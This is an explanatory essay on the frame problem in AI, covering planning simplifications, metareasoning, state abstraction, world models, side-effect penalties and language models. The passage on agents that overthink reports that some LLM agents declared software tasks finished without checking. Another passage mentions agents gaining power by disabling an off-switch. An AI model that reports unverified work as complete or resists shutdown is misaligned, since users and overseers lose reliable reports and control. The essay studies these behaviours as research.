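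In another example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves. This suggests that she is going cycling and therefore has her bicycle with her, but she may be wearing them because she has lost her usual gloves. With one choice of numbers, the probability that she has her bicycle is 67 per cent. Someone who doesn't consider this second explanation would put it at 95 per cent.

That is a big error, but it can lead to better guesses. Suppose that people guess "yes" with the probability their model gives it. With the full model, they say yes 67 per cent of the time and are right about 56 per cent of the time. With the smaller model, they say yes 95 per cent of the time and are right about 66 per cent. The advantage comes from this crude way of guessing. Someone who always gave the likelier answer would say yes with either model and be right 67 per cent of the time. Averaged over more than seven million choices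 of numbers, the crude guesser loses only about 0.02 of the value of a correct answer by leaving out the lost gloves.

Psychologists have found that people ignore alternative causes more when they predict an effect from its cause than when they diagnose a cause from its effect. Icard and Goodman calculate that this is roughly what people should do, because ignoring an alternative loses about 0.36 bits on average in prediction and 0.92 in diagnosis, if the effect happens by itself 5 per cent of the time. But this explanation depends on how people use their models, since the crude guesser loses more by ignoring alternatives in prediction than in diagnosis. People also ignore alternatives in some cases where this makes their predictions badly wrong. They may be following a rule that suits each kind of question on the whole, without finding the best model each time.

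### Simplifying without the full model

The formulas for construals and for causal models share a serious problem. Judging a simplification requires comparing how well it does with how well the full task does, and anyone who can work that out has no need to simplify. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) calls it a paradox that finding the best simplification takes more computation than including everything. It cites a 1991 paper by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald on this point.

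Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by trying every combination of obstacles. With seven obstacles there are 128 combinations, but with 30 there are more than a billion, and the program has to find a plan for each. They don't claim that people do this, and they leave how people find good construals to future research. Icard and Goodman similarly admit that their analysis is from a "god's eye" point of view. Both theories can be correct about which simplifications people use without explaining how people arrive at them. That may be enough for a psychologist, but an engineer building a robot also needs a method for finding the simplifications.

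A planner could avoid the paradox by choosing a simplification for a whole class of problems and reusing it, so that it has to search for one only once. Icard and Goodman make a similar suggestion, that people may settle on what to ignore for prediction in general. A planner could also start with too little and add to it when something goes wrong, much as Silver and colleagues' program lowers its threshold when planning fails. Icard and Goodman mention evidence that people add a new cause to their mental model when they meet an apparent contradiction. But starting with too little works only if the planner can detect the problem in time, and R1 had no sign that it had left something out until the explosion.

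*"Just in Time" World Modeling* offers a more specific method, in which the planner builds its representation while using it. The planner starts simulating a course of action with very little in its model. As the simulation runs, the planner scans the scene near the simulation's next steps and adds objects likely to matter there. It never compares whole construals, so it doesn't need the full model. In tests on mazes like Ho and colleagues' and on physical reasoning problems, the method used fewer objects on average than methods that choose everything in advance, and it performed just as well. The researchers also report that people's behaviour fits this account.

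The robot would do well with this method. When it imagined pulling the wagon, it would look at the wagon, see the bomb, and add it to the model before imagining the next step. It wouldn't add the walls, because the wagon doesn't touch them.

However, the method relies on relevant things being close to the action. If the bomb were on a shelf in the next room, with a thin wire running to the wagon's axle, a scan around the wagon might miss it. A scan that followed wires would find it, but someone or something would have to teach the planner that wires matter. The method also needs a scene to scan. A robot planning tomorrow's work from memory has to search its memory instead, and one memory can be relevant to another without being close to it in any obvious sense.

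### The value of more thought

Even with a good way to add things to its model, the robot has to stop adding them at some point and go in. Russell and Wefald proposed treating thinking as an action that has benefits and costs like any other. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make in the decision, minus the cost of the time it takes:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(a_t)\big] - V(a_0) - \mathrm{cost}(t)$$

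Here $a_0$ is the action the robot would take now, $a_t$ is the action it would take after thinking for time $t$, and $V$ is how good an action is. If the value is positive, the robot should think, and otherwise it should act. Reasoning about whether further thought is worth the time is called metareasoning. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies a similar idea to people, treating human thought as the best use of limited computational resources.

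Suppose that a saved battery is worth 100 points to the robot, and that each minute of delay subtracts 5 as a rough allowance for the risk that the bomb will go off. The robot is about to pull the wagon out, but it estimates a 30 per cent chance that something on the wagon will ruin the plan, so the plan is worth 70. If a minute's thought would reveal any such problem and a way to fix it, the plan's value would rise to 100. The gain of 30 is more than the 5 lost to the delay, so the robot should think before it acts.

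The robot could instead spend the minute considering the colour of the walls. If this has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning a failing plan into a successful one, the expected gain is 0.01, far less than 5. The robot only has to judge that the question isn't worth a minute, which it can do without proving that the colour is irrelevant.

After thinking about the wagon, the robot may still estimate a 2 per cent chance that it has missed something. Another minute of thought could gain it at most 2 and would lose it 5, so it should go in. One time in 50, it will lose the battery because of something it could have found, but it will do better on average than a robot that always keeps looking.

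In these terms, R1 stops too early because it treats its plan as certain to succeed and so assigns no value to further thought. R1D1 and R2D1 never check whether the next deduction is worth making.

Looking one thought ahead can also make a robot stop too soon. Suppose it takes one minute to notice the bomb and another to work out that the bomb can be lifted down. The first minute alone gives the robot no better plan, so that minute appears to be worth −5, and the robot goes straight in. The two minutes together would be worth 20, a gain of 30 minus 10 for the time spent. A robot could avoid this mistake by evaluating sequences of thoughts, but these multiply just as sequences of actions do.

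### Deciding whether to decide

Estimating how valuable a thought would be also takes time. If the robot has 1,000 questions it could consider and spends a second estimating the value of each, it will spend more than 16 minutes outside the door before it starts on the most valuable one. It could first ask whether these estimates are worth the time, but answering that question also takes time, and so does deciding whether to answer it. At some level, the robot has to follow a rule without working out whether the rule is worth following.

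The simplest such rule is a fixed limit, such as thinking for one minute and then acting. This takes no time to apply, but it treats every task alike. In the wagon task, the minute produces a net gain of 25. Suppose the robot's other tasks are routine, and a minute's thought gains only 1 in each, which becomes a net loss of 4 once the delay is counted. If one task in five is like the wagon task, the rule gains an average of 1.8 per task. If only one in ten is, the rule loses an average of 1.1 per task, and the robot would do better never to stop and think. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to know what kinds of task the robot will meet and how often.

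People probably use a more flexible method. Morris and colleagues suggest that people think of a few options, evaluate them, and keep thinking of more until one is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The search stops sooner when the task is easy. But a robot using this method relies on its own evaluation of its plan, so it can stop at a bad plan that it rates highly, as R1 did.

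A robot could also learn from experience when thinking is useful. If thinking about what is on a wagon has often changed its plans and thinking about walls hardly ever has, it can pause at wagons and ignore walls without calculating anything. The robot does most of the work earlier, when there is no bomb to deal with. Like cached values, such a habit will mislead the robot in a situation that looks familiar but isn't.

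Jerry Fodor thought the frame problem included the question of when to stop thinking. He believed that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. If so, a thinker can never be sure that the next thought won't change the conclusion. Stopping rules don't provide that certainty, but a robot can act sensibly without it, as long as it has a fair idea of how often more thought would help. Fodor could reply that this only replaces one problem with another, because the robot still needs a source for the 30 per cent for the wagon and the one in 10,000 for the walls. In the example, a person who knows what bombs and paint do supplies these figures.

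### Agents that think instead of looking

Something like R1D1's failure has since occurred in real programs. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it issue commands, such as one that runs a software test, and read the results. They have also trained some models, called reasoning models, to write out long chains of thought before they answer or act.

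Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied how 19 models divided their effort between thinking and acting. They gave the models real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test set and examined about 4,000 attempts. Some agents kept making elaborate plans while doing almost nothing ("analysis paralysis"). Others issued a string of commands at once, even though each command depended on the one before having worked. Still others gave up or declared the task finished without checking. Cuadron and colleagues count all three as overthinking, by which they mean relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting information from its surroundings.

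Another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for overthinking without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. Its scores agreed well with those of four human experts, though the experts scored only 20 attempts. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. The paper describes this gap as nearly threefold, but the ratio of these averages is about 1.6. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems.

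That correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. A model may fall back on its own reasoning because nothing it tries works, and Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this happens with smaller models. They did find a practical use for the overthinking scores. OpenAI's o1 has a setting for how much effort to spend on reasoning, which is a stopping rule that a person chooses in advance. It solved 29.1 per cent of the problems for $1,400 with high effort, and 21.0 per cent for $400 with low effort. Running it twice with low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3 per cent for $800, and keeping the lowest-scoring of three attempts solved 30.3 per cent for $1,200.

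However, o1's average overthinking score was slightly higher with low reasoning effort (2.8) than with high effort (2.4), although the scores varied a great deal from one attempt to another. Limiting the length of reasoning would therefore miss part of the problem, which is that the agents reason about things they could check. Cuadron and colleagues point out that unlimited thinking time would not help an agent whose picture of its surroundings is wrong. R1D1 could deduce forever from a memory that left out the bomb, while a glance at the wagon would reveal it. At the door, the robot can think, look or go in, and looking often gains the most for the time it takes.

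These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact scores are a poor guide to newer ones. The differences between them still suggest that training affects how readily an agent checks things. When o1 used its built-in ability to call software tools, its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and it solved 47.7 per cent of the problems instead of 29.1. On another test, the same change raised the result only from 36 to 41 per cent, so tool use probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model unrelated to Dennett's robot, overthought about as much as a comparable model without the reasoning training. Cuadron and colleagues think this may be partly because its developers did little reinforcement learning (training by reward) on software tasks. If they are right, rewards can teach an agent to keep thinking when it should look, and different rewards might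 teach it to look sooner.

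## Learning what matters from reward

An agent can also learn what matters from the results of its actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A robot that had pulled hundreds of wagons out of rooms, some with bombs aboard, could learn that bombs affect the outcome and wall colours don't, without anyone marking either as relevant. It wouldn't need the written list of each action's effects that planners require to prune a task, but it would need experience, including trials in which a bomb exploded.

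Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Like the wagon task, an MDP has states and actions. It also has a probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for taking each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a factor $\gamma$, such as 0.9.

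### When two states can count as one

State abstraction merges states whose differences don't matter. It can be strict or loose, and *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals into five grades of strictness. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists what an agent can safely do with each grade. The last column covers Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of an action's value after every step.

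| Merge two states if they have the same... | Is the best plan in the merged task best in the real one? | Does Q-learning end up with the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions for every action (same model) | yes | yes |
| action values under every policy | yes | yes |
| action values under the best policy | yes | yes |
| best action, with the same value | yes | yes, though its estimates may never settle |
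| best action | not always | not always |

Lower rows generally merge more states. Walsh and Littman's group illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent can also change a colour and a counter, neither of which helps it reach its goal. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so an abstraction that preserves the value of every action has to keep the colour. But changing the colour is never the best action, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour. With ten colours and ten counter settings, the stricter abstraction reduces the 100 states at each grid position to ten, and the looser one reduces them to one.

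Two states can share a best action and still differ in ways that matter to an agent's earlier choices. Jong and Stone (2005) give a small example in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. An agent can take no reward now and move to a state where the best action yields a reward of 3, or take a reward of 1 now and move to a state where the same action is best but yields only 1. If it merges the two later states because they share a best action, both choices seem to lead to the same place, so the agent takes the immediate reward and finishes with a total of 2 instead of 3.

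Jong and Stone also tried to discover irrelevance automatically, in a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. To detect this, their program learned the task from scratch 25 times, taking about 75,000 steps each time, and then tested whether the same action was best whatever the destination. This took nearly two million steps for a task with 500 states. By then the program had already learned the task, so the discovery could save work only on later, similar ones. As with lifting the bomb by hand or by crane, if an agent has two copies of the same useful fact, either is irrelevant as long as the agent keeps the other, but it can't drop both.

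### Wall colour and the bomb

The strictest condition, having the same model, is called bisimulation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, work first presented in 2004, define it as follows:

$$s \sim s' \iff \forall a:\; r_s^a = r_{s'}^a \;\text{ and }\; \forall C:\; P_s^a(C) = P_{s'}^a(C)$$

Two states are equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading from either one into each group of equivalent states. The definition refers to itself, but a program can find the groups by starting with all the states in one group and splitting groups until the states within each group meet the condition.

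Suppose the robot has unlocked the door. The bomb is on the wagon or off it, and the walls are white or red. The robot can pull the wagon, lift the bomb off or paint the walls red. Pulling ends the task and gives a reward of 1 if the bomb is off the wagon and 0 if it is on. Nothing else gives a reward, and lifting has no effect when the bomb is already off. The program first separates the states where pulling gives a reward of 1 from the rest. It then separates the states with the bomb on the wagon from the finished task, because lifting the bomb off leads to a state where pulling gives that reward. The program ends with three groups, which are bomb on, bomb off and task over, and it never separates states by wall color.

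Exact equivalence is fragile, however. Suppose the robot's records suggest that the wagon jams for good 1.0 per cent of the time beside white walls and 1.1 per cent beside red ones. The difference may be chance, but it is enough to put the two wall colours in separate groups. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with a distance. A common form of it, which *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out, is:

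$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r_s^a - r_{s'}^a| + \gamma\, W_d(P_s^a, P_{s'}^a) \Big)$$

$W_d$ is the cheapest way to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other, where moving probability between two states costs the distance between them. If every action has a single certain outcome, $W_d$ is just the distance between the two next states. A program sets all distances to zero, applies the formula to every pair, and repeats until the numbers settle. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and no jams, the distances come out as follows:

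| States compared | Pull | Lift | Paint | Distance (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and red walls, bomb aboard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White and red walls, bomb off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bomb aboard and bomb off, white walls | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The robot ignores the colour of the walls but keeps track of the bomb's position. Even if the doubtful jamming records were included, the distance between the white-wall and red-wall states would be only about 0.001, so a robot that merges states less than 0.01 apart would still ignore the colour.

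The distance is also an upper limit on how much the values of two states can differ. With the bomb off, the robot can collect a reward of 1 at once. With the bomb aboard, it can collect 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9. The values therefore differ by only 0.1, but the distance is 1, because the formula uses the action that separates the two states most, which is pulling. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the measure as overly pessimistic for this reason, and mentions a variant that compares states only under the agent's own policy. The pessimism is useful for this robot, because it has to know not to pull the wagon with the bomb aboard.

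Finding the exact groups requires a complete list of states and takes time proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. For the wagon task, with 256 states and five actions, that is about 84 million operations. Twenty more idle facts would raise it to about $10^{26}$. Like the exact tests for planners, the calculation defines relevance well but doesn't give a robot a practical way to find it. Programs that work from camera images have to learn an approximation.

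### Three kinds of world model

A world model learns to predict the results of an action. It usually has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers called a latent representation, and a predictor, which predicts how those numbers will change. The training target determines which features of the image are kept, without the designer specifying them. There are three main kinds of training target.

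**Rebuilding the image.** Dreamer, a series of programs that began in 2019, trains its world model partly by making it reconstruct each image from the latent representation. This trains the encoder to keep whatever fills the picture. Suppose the program squares the error in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. Getting all 40,000 pixels of a wall wrong by 0.05 gives a total error of 100, and so does missing a black wire of 100 pixels against a white wall. If the latent representation is too small for everything, the encoder may keep the shading of the plaster and drop the wire, even if the wire leads to a bomb. This kind of model throws away whatever is small or hard to draw. Hauri and Zenke (2026) say in *Dreamer-CDP* that reconstruction can also make representations sensitive to details that don't matter to the task.

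MuZero, a program that Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules. At each step, its model predicts the reward, the value of the position and the move to make. The latent representation doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board, so the encoder can drop anything that doesn't help with those predictions.

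Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea an exact form in the same year. A model is *value equivalent* to the real world, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$, if looking one step ahead gives the same answer in both:

$$r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v = \tilde{r}_\pi + \gamma \tilde{P}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The symbols with a tilde belong to the model. Whether a model is value equivalent depends heavily on which policies are considered. R1's faulty model, in which the bomb never leaves the room, is value equivalent for the single policy of lifting the bomb down whenever it is aboard and then pulling, because a robot following that policy never pulls the wagon with the bomb aboard. For the policy of pulling straight away, the model predicts a reward of 1, but the real reward is 0. So a robot that had only practised the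 safe routine could have a model that was perfect for everything it did and still wrong about the bomb. This seems to happen in practice. Jinke He and colleagues reported in 2023 that MuZero's model became less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had gathered its training data.

Grimm and colleagues also showed that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the world is left. An agent that has to handle a very wide range of policies and value functions can therefore leave little out of its model.

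**Predicting the representation itself.** In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes both the present observation $x$ and the later one $y$, and learns to predict the second code from the first. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) writes this as:

$$z_x = f_\theta(x), \qquad z_y = f_\theta(y), \qquad \hat{z}_y = g_\theta(z_x, c), \qquad \mathcal{L} = d(\hat{z}_y, z_y)$$

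Here $f_\theta$ is the encoder, $g_\theta$ the predictor, $c$ any further information, such as the robot's action, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error that training reduces. Training uses no reward and does not require redrawing any image. The encoder can drop whatever the predictor fails to predict, such as the exact flicker of a lamp. However, *Delta-JEPA* (2026) points out that if the encoder gives every image the same code, prediction is perfect but the code is useless. Designers add further training targets to prevent this failure, which is called collapse.

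### Unpredictable is not irrelevant

Dropping what can't be predicted removes the lamp's flicker, but it could also remove a person who may step into the corridor at any moment, which matters to a robot pulling a wagon. A JEPA can also keep irrelevant details because they are predictable, such as the time on a wall clock, when the only clock that matters to the robot is the one on the bomb.

Vlad Sobal and colleagues found this second mistake in a simple experiment in 2022. They trained JEPAs on images of a moving dot with noise in the background, and checked whether the representation contained the dot's position. The JEPAs did at least as well as models that reconstruct the image when the noise changed at every step, but failed when it stayed fixed. A fixed background is very easy to predict, so the encoder could satisfy its training target by describing the background and ignoring the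 dot.

Learning from reward avoids both mistakes in principle, because reward does not depend on whether something is predictable. But reward is only a single number per step, often zero, while an image has thousands of pixels, so designers add prediction targets.

### Experiments with distracting backgrounds

Researchers commonly test whether an agent ignores irrelevant things by putting a video behind a simulated robot. Around 2020, several groups reported that training an encoder to reproduce bisimulation distances helped agents do so. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) checked those claims in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, using seven methods and 370 combinations of task and noise. Five of the methods learn such distances. Of the two simpler methods, SAC learns from reward alone, and DeepMDP also learns to predict the reward and its own next representation.

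The usual test was too easy. SAC and DeepMDP did almost as well with a greyscale video background as with a plain one. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting, although it contains nothing worth predicting. DBC, one of the best-known distance methods, did worst of the seven methods tested. A small change to the networks, adding layer normalisation to keep their internal numbers on a common scale, mattered more than the distances did. It raised DeepMDP's score on one task, turning an object with a robot finger, from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

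Good scores might still hide a poor filter, so Luo and colleagues measured the filtering directly. They compared pairs of observations that differ only in noise with pairs picked at random:

$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

Pos is the average distance between the representations in the first kind of pair, and Neg is the average in the second. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter scores 0 if changing the noise moves the representation as much as changing the scene. Bisimulation is a good definition of what to ignore, but training on bisimulation distances is currently a weak way to teach an encoder to ignore it. Encoders trained only on these distances filtered out some noise, but encoders trained only to predict their own next representation filtered out more, and adding bisimulation distances to the prediction target generally didn't help.

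Results from 2026 mostly concern JEPA models. Hauri and Zenke replaced Dreamer's reconstruction with a JEPA-style predictor and matched Dreamer's performance on Crafter, a survival game where earlier models without reconstruction had done worse. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that its model, LeWAM, retained more information about the task on average than the reconstruction models it was compared with. LeWAM ignored distractors about as well as LeWM, another recent JEPA.

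LeWM's own record is much less reassuring. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, trained it on simulated tasks with two coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the picture. The rectangles never covered anything that mattered. The table gives success rates without and with them, for LeWM, for a related model called SMWM, and for the researchers' own CF-JEPA:

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
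|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move a thin arm to a target) | 86% → 7% | 66% → 10% | 61% → 48% |
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 96% → 1% | 83% → 86% | 78% → 87% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 74% → 42% | 84% → 84% | 81% → 85% |
| TwoRoom (find the way between rooms) | 87% → 33% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 95% |

The LeWM and SMWM figures without rectangles come from those models' original papers, so small differences mean little, but LeWM's losses are not small. Each rectangle moves at a constant speed, which makes it easy to predict and may be why the encoder captures it. *Dueling World Models* (2026) identifies a related weakness in standard JEPA predictors, which have no mechanism for separating what the action changes from what would have happened anyway.

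CF-JEPA enforces such a separation. It splits each representation into 128 numbers for what the robot can control and 64 for everything else. During training, a small network predicts the robot's action from changes in each part. The encoder is rewarded when the prediction from the first part is right and penalized when the prediction from the second part is right. The robot then plans with the first part only. With 64 rectangles in PushT, CF-JEPA still succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for SMWM.

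The Cube results are weak evidence of how well the models ignore distractions. Byrd and colleagues found that the robot succeeded just as often when the camera couldn't see it, because the arm's controller needs only the goal. The models again performed differently on a similar task with sixteen rectangles, in which the robot had to see its own arm. At the strictest accuracy, CF-JEPA succeeded 35 per cent of the time and the other two about 22 per cent.

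CF-JEPA also did better on PushT with distractions than without. The researchers suspect that a clean PushT image contains nothing uncontrollable, so the 64 numbers reserved for irrelevant things end up storing useful information. If so, the model must discard some information even when everything in view matters.

A more basic problem is that being controllable is no better a sign of relevance than being predictable. In the wagon task, the robot can paint the walls, so CF-JEPA would probably keep their colour. The robot can't affect the bomb's clock, so CF-JEPA would discard the clock along with the rectangles. Byrd and colleagues assume that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part. A bomb would break this assumption, just as they say a person working beside the robot would.

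In all these experiments, the designers decided in advance which part of the picture was noise and made sure that it never affected the reward, which makes the agents look more capable than they are.

### What one reward can't teach

When an agent learns relevance from a reward, what it learns is specific to that reward. After a month of rescuing batteries, the robot may have an encoder that gives white and red walls the same code. If its next job is to report which rooms need painting, planning cannot recover the colour, and the robot has to retrain its encoder. A model that reconstructs images might still have the colour, so reconstruction is not necessarily wasted effort.

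As a cautious remedy, Walsh and colleagues suggest learning from several tasks and keeping any feature that mattered in at least one. They warn that this can still fail if the agent has seen few tasks or the new task is unusual. Under this rule, the list of features to keep also never gets shorter as the agent gains experience.

Rare dangers are even harder to learn. If one wagon in 1,000 carries a bomb, a robot has a 61 per cent chance of moving 500 wagons without meeting one. In that case, a model that ignores bombs is right every time. Over a longer run it is still right 999 times in 1,000, so using part of a small representation to track bombs would do little to reduce the average error in training. Designers can make the penalty for an explosion enormous, or show the agent the rare cases more often, but only if they already know about bombs.

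The agent also has to experience a consequence before it can learn from it. The reward for pulling out the wagon would have been very informative, but the bomb would have destroyed R1 before it could learn from that reward. Robots can share records, and most learn in simulators, where explosions do no damage, but a simulator contains a bomb only if somebody thought to include one.

### Penalties for side effects

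Suppose the robot has learned its task perfectly, and the shortest way to the battery goes through a vase. The reward depends only on batteries, so the vase is irrelevant in every sense defined so far, and the robot breaks it. Listing everything the robot must not break would again require the designer to write an endless list, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for unnecessary changes.

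Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. The agent pays for making states harder to reach than they would have been otherwise:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state for comparison, and $R(x;y)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. If the robot moves the vase aside and could put it back, the penalty is small.

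A poorly chosen baseline can give an agent bad incentives, as Krakovna's group showed in small grid worlds. In one, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks there, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match. The researchers removed both incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

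The wagon task shows that the penalty doesn't separate changes that matter from those that don't. If each state counts as either reachable or not, the robot can reach eight states once the door is open. Pulling the wagon out with the bomb aboard leaves two, a loss of six. Lifting the bomb down leaves four, and then pulling the wagon out leaves two, which is also a loss of six. R1's plan and the safe one therefore get the same penalty, and painting the walls, which loses four states, is penalised as much as lifting the bomb down. The safe plan would get a smaller penalty than R1's if the robot could also push the wagon back and put the bomb back on it, and if the description recorded that the explosion destroys the battery for good. Someone would have to write that fact into the description, or the robot would have to learn it.

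*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, counts goals instead of states. The agent has a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and pays whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i$ is the value of an action for extra goal $i$, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty treats gains and losses in value equally, so an agent that would become more powerful by disabling its off-switch is penalized for that too. After tests in grid worlds, Turner and two colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a larger game in which careless moves can wreck patterns of living cells. With just one random extra goal, the agent finished its tasks while avoiding many of the side effects.

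Surprisingly, random goals may protect what people value, if most goals depend on some of the same things, such as being able to move around and finding objects unbroken. An action that wrecks the surroundings would then tend to affect many goals at once. This is plausible when an action smashes up a room, but less so when it breaks a vase, which hardly any random goal would need.

Both penalties also treat inaction as harmless, but if a robot's battery is in a room with a ticking bomb, doing nothing lets the bomb destroy it. Both can also count only the changes that the agent's model represents. A model trained like MuZero's, on a reward for batteries, may leave out the vase, in which case the penalty can't count damage to it.

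### What a tidy room reveals

Rohin Shah and colleagues took a different approach in 2019. People have usually been living in a room before a robot arrives, and they have arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase is unbroken in the middle of the floor, they must have been walking around it, which suggests that they care about it. The robot can learn this from a single look, without breaking anything.

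In their method, the robot considers different things that people might care about, represented by weights $\theta$, and asks how likely each would be to produce the room it sees:

$$P(\theta \mid s_0) \propto P(s_0 \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

$s_0$ is the state of the room when the robot arrives. To find $P(s_0 \mid \theta)$, the program adds up the probabilities of all the ways people with preferences $\theta$ could have behaved over some earlier period and left the room in that state.

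Suppose that people who care about the vase leave it intact 99 per cent of the time when they cross the room, and people who don't care leave it intact half the time. The robot initially considers both equally likely. If people have crossed the room once, an intact vase raises the probability that they care to 66 per cent. If they have crossed it ten times, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent. An intact vase can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on how long the robot believes people have been there.

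Shah's group tested this in grid worlds. The robot learned to go around the vase. When the vase stood far from anywhere the person would have walked, the robot correctly learned nothing about it, because the vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it. In another test, the robot worked out that it could use up a spare battery to keep a toy train running, which a general penalty on irreversible changes would discourage. In a third, it inferred from a partly filled basket that people wanted apples collected, though no one had given it that goal.

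These worlds are small, and the robot was told how they worked, how people choose their actions, how long people had been acting, and which features of the room they might care about. In 2021, David Lindner and colleagues, including Shah, developed a version that learns the features and the workings of the world from data, and used it to teach simulated robots skills such as balancing from a few example states. The robot at the door would still have trouble. An unbroken vase is evidence of what people want because they had chances to break it, but an unexploded bomb with its timer running is not, because nobody has had to walk around it.

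## Relevance learned from human text: language models

People's writing, like the state of their rooms, is evidence of what matters to them. People who write guides to moving a refrigerator include emptying it and measuring the doorway, but leave out its distance from the Moon. Language models learn from enormous amounts of such text, and they can usually answer a question about moving a refrigerator sensibly even though nobody has given them a list of what is relevant.

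### How text teaches relevance

Developers train a language model to predict each word of a text from the words before it. (Models really work with fragments of words, called tokens.) Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a text reads "before you pull the cart out, check what is on it". If the model gave "on" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the total, and if it gave 0.01, the word adds 4.6. After many texts about carts, the model gives high probabilities to sentences about their loads and low ones to sentences about the colour of the shed. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, which adds more human judgements about what to mention.

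It is harder for a model to learn from what people leave out, because they omit both what is irrelevant and what is obvious. Nobody writes that pulling a wagon leaves the walls white, because it doesn't matter. Hardly anybody writes that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, which can matter but which every reader already knows. A model has to use indirect evidence to tell the two kinds of omission apart, such as a story in which someone reaches for the bottle and finds it empty.

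Most language models also use a mechanism called attention, which weights the items in the input. To process one word, the model computes a list of numbers $q$ for that word and a list $k_i$ for each item $i$ it can draw on. The weight of item $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. Suppose the model is working out what will happen when the robot pulls the wagon, and the exponents are 4 for "the bomb is on the wagon", 1 for "the robot holds the key" and 0 for "the walls are white". The weights are then 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. Real models compute many sets of weights at once, and a large weight doesn't prove that an item determined the answer.

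Attention resembles R2D1's procedure in that it scores the walls as well as the bomb. A single set of weights for a 1,000-word input requires 500,500 scores if each word can draw on itself and every earlier word. But each score takes only a little arithmetic, and a computer can calculate many at once. Unlike R2D1, the model doesn't have to derive anything about the walls before scoring them.

### Items nobody mentioned

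Attention can weight the bomb's position only if that position is in the input. If a person tells the model that there is a battery on a wagon and a bomb somewhere in the room, the model has to generate the question of whether the bomb is on the wagon too. It can do so only by drawing on its training or getting more information.

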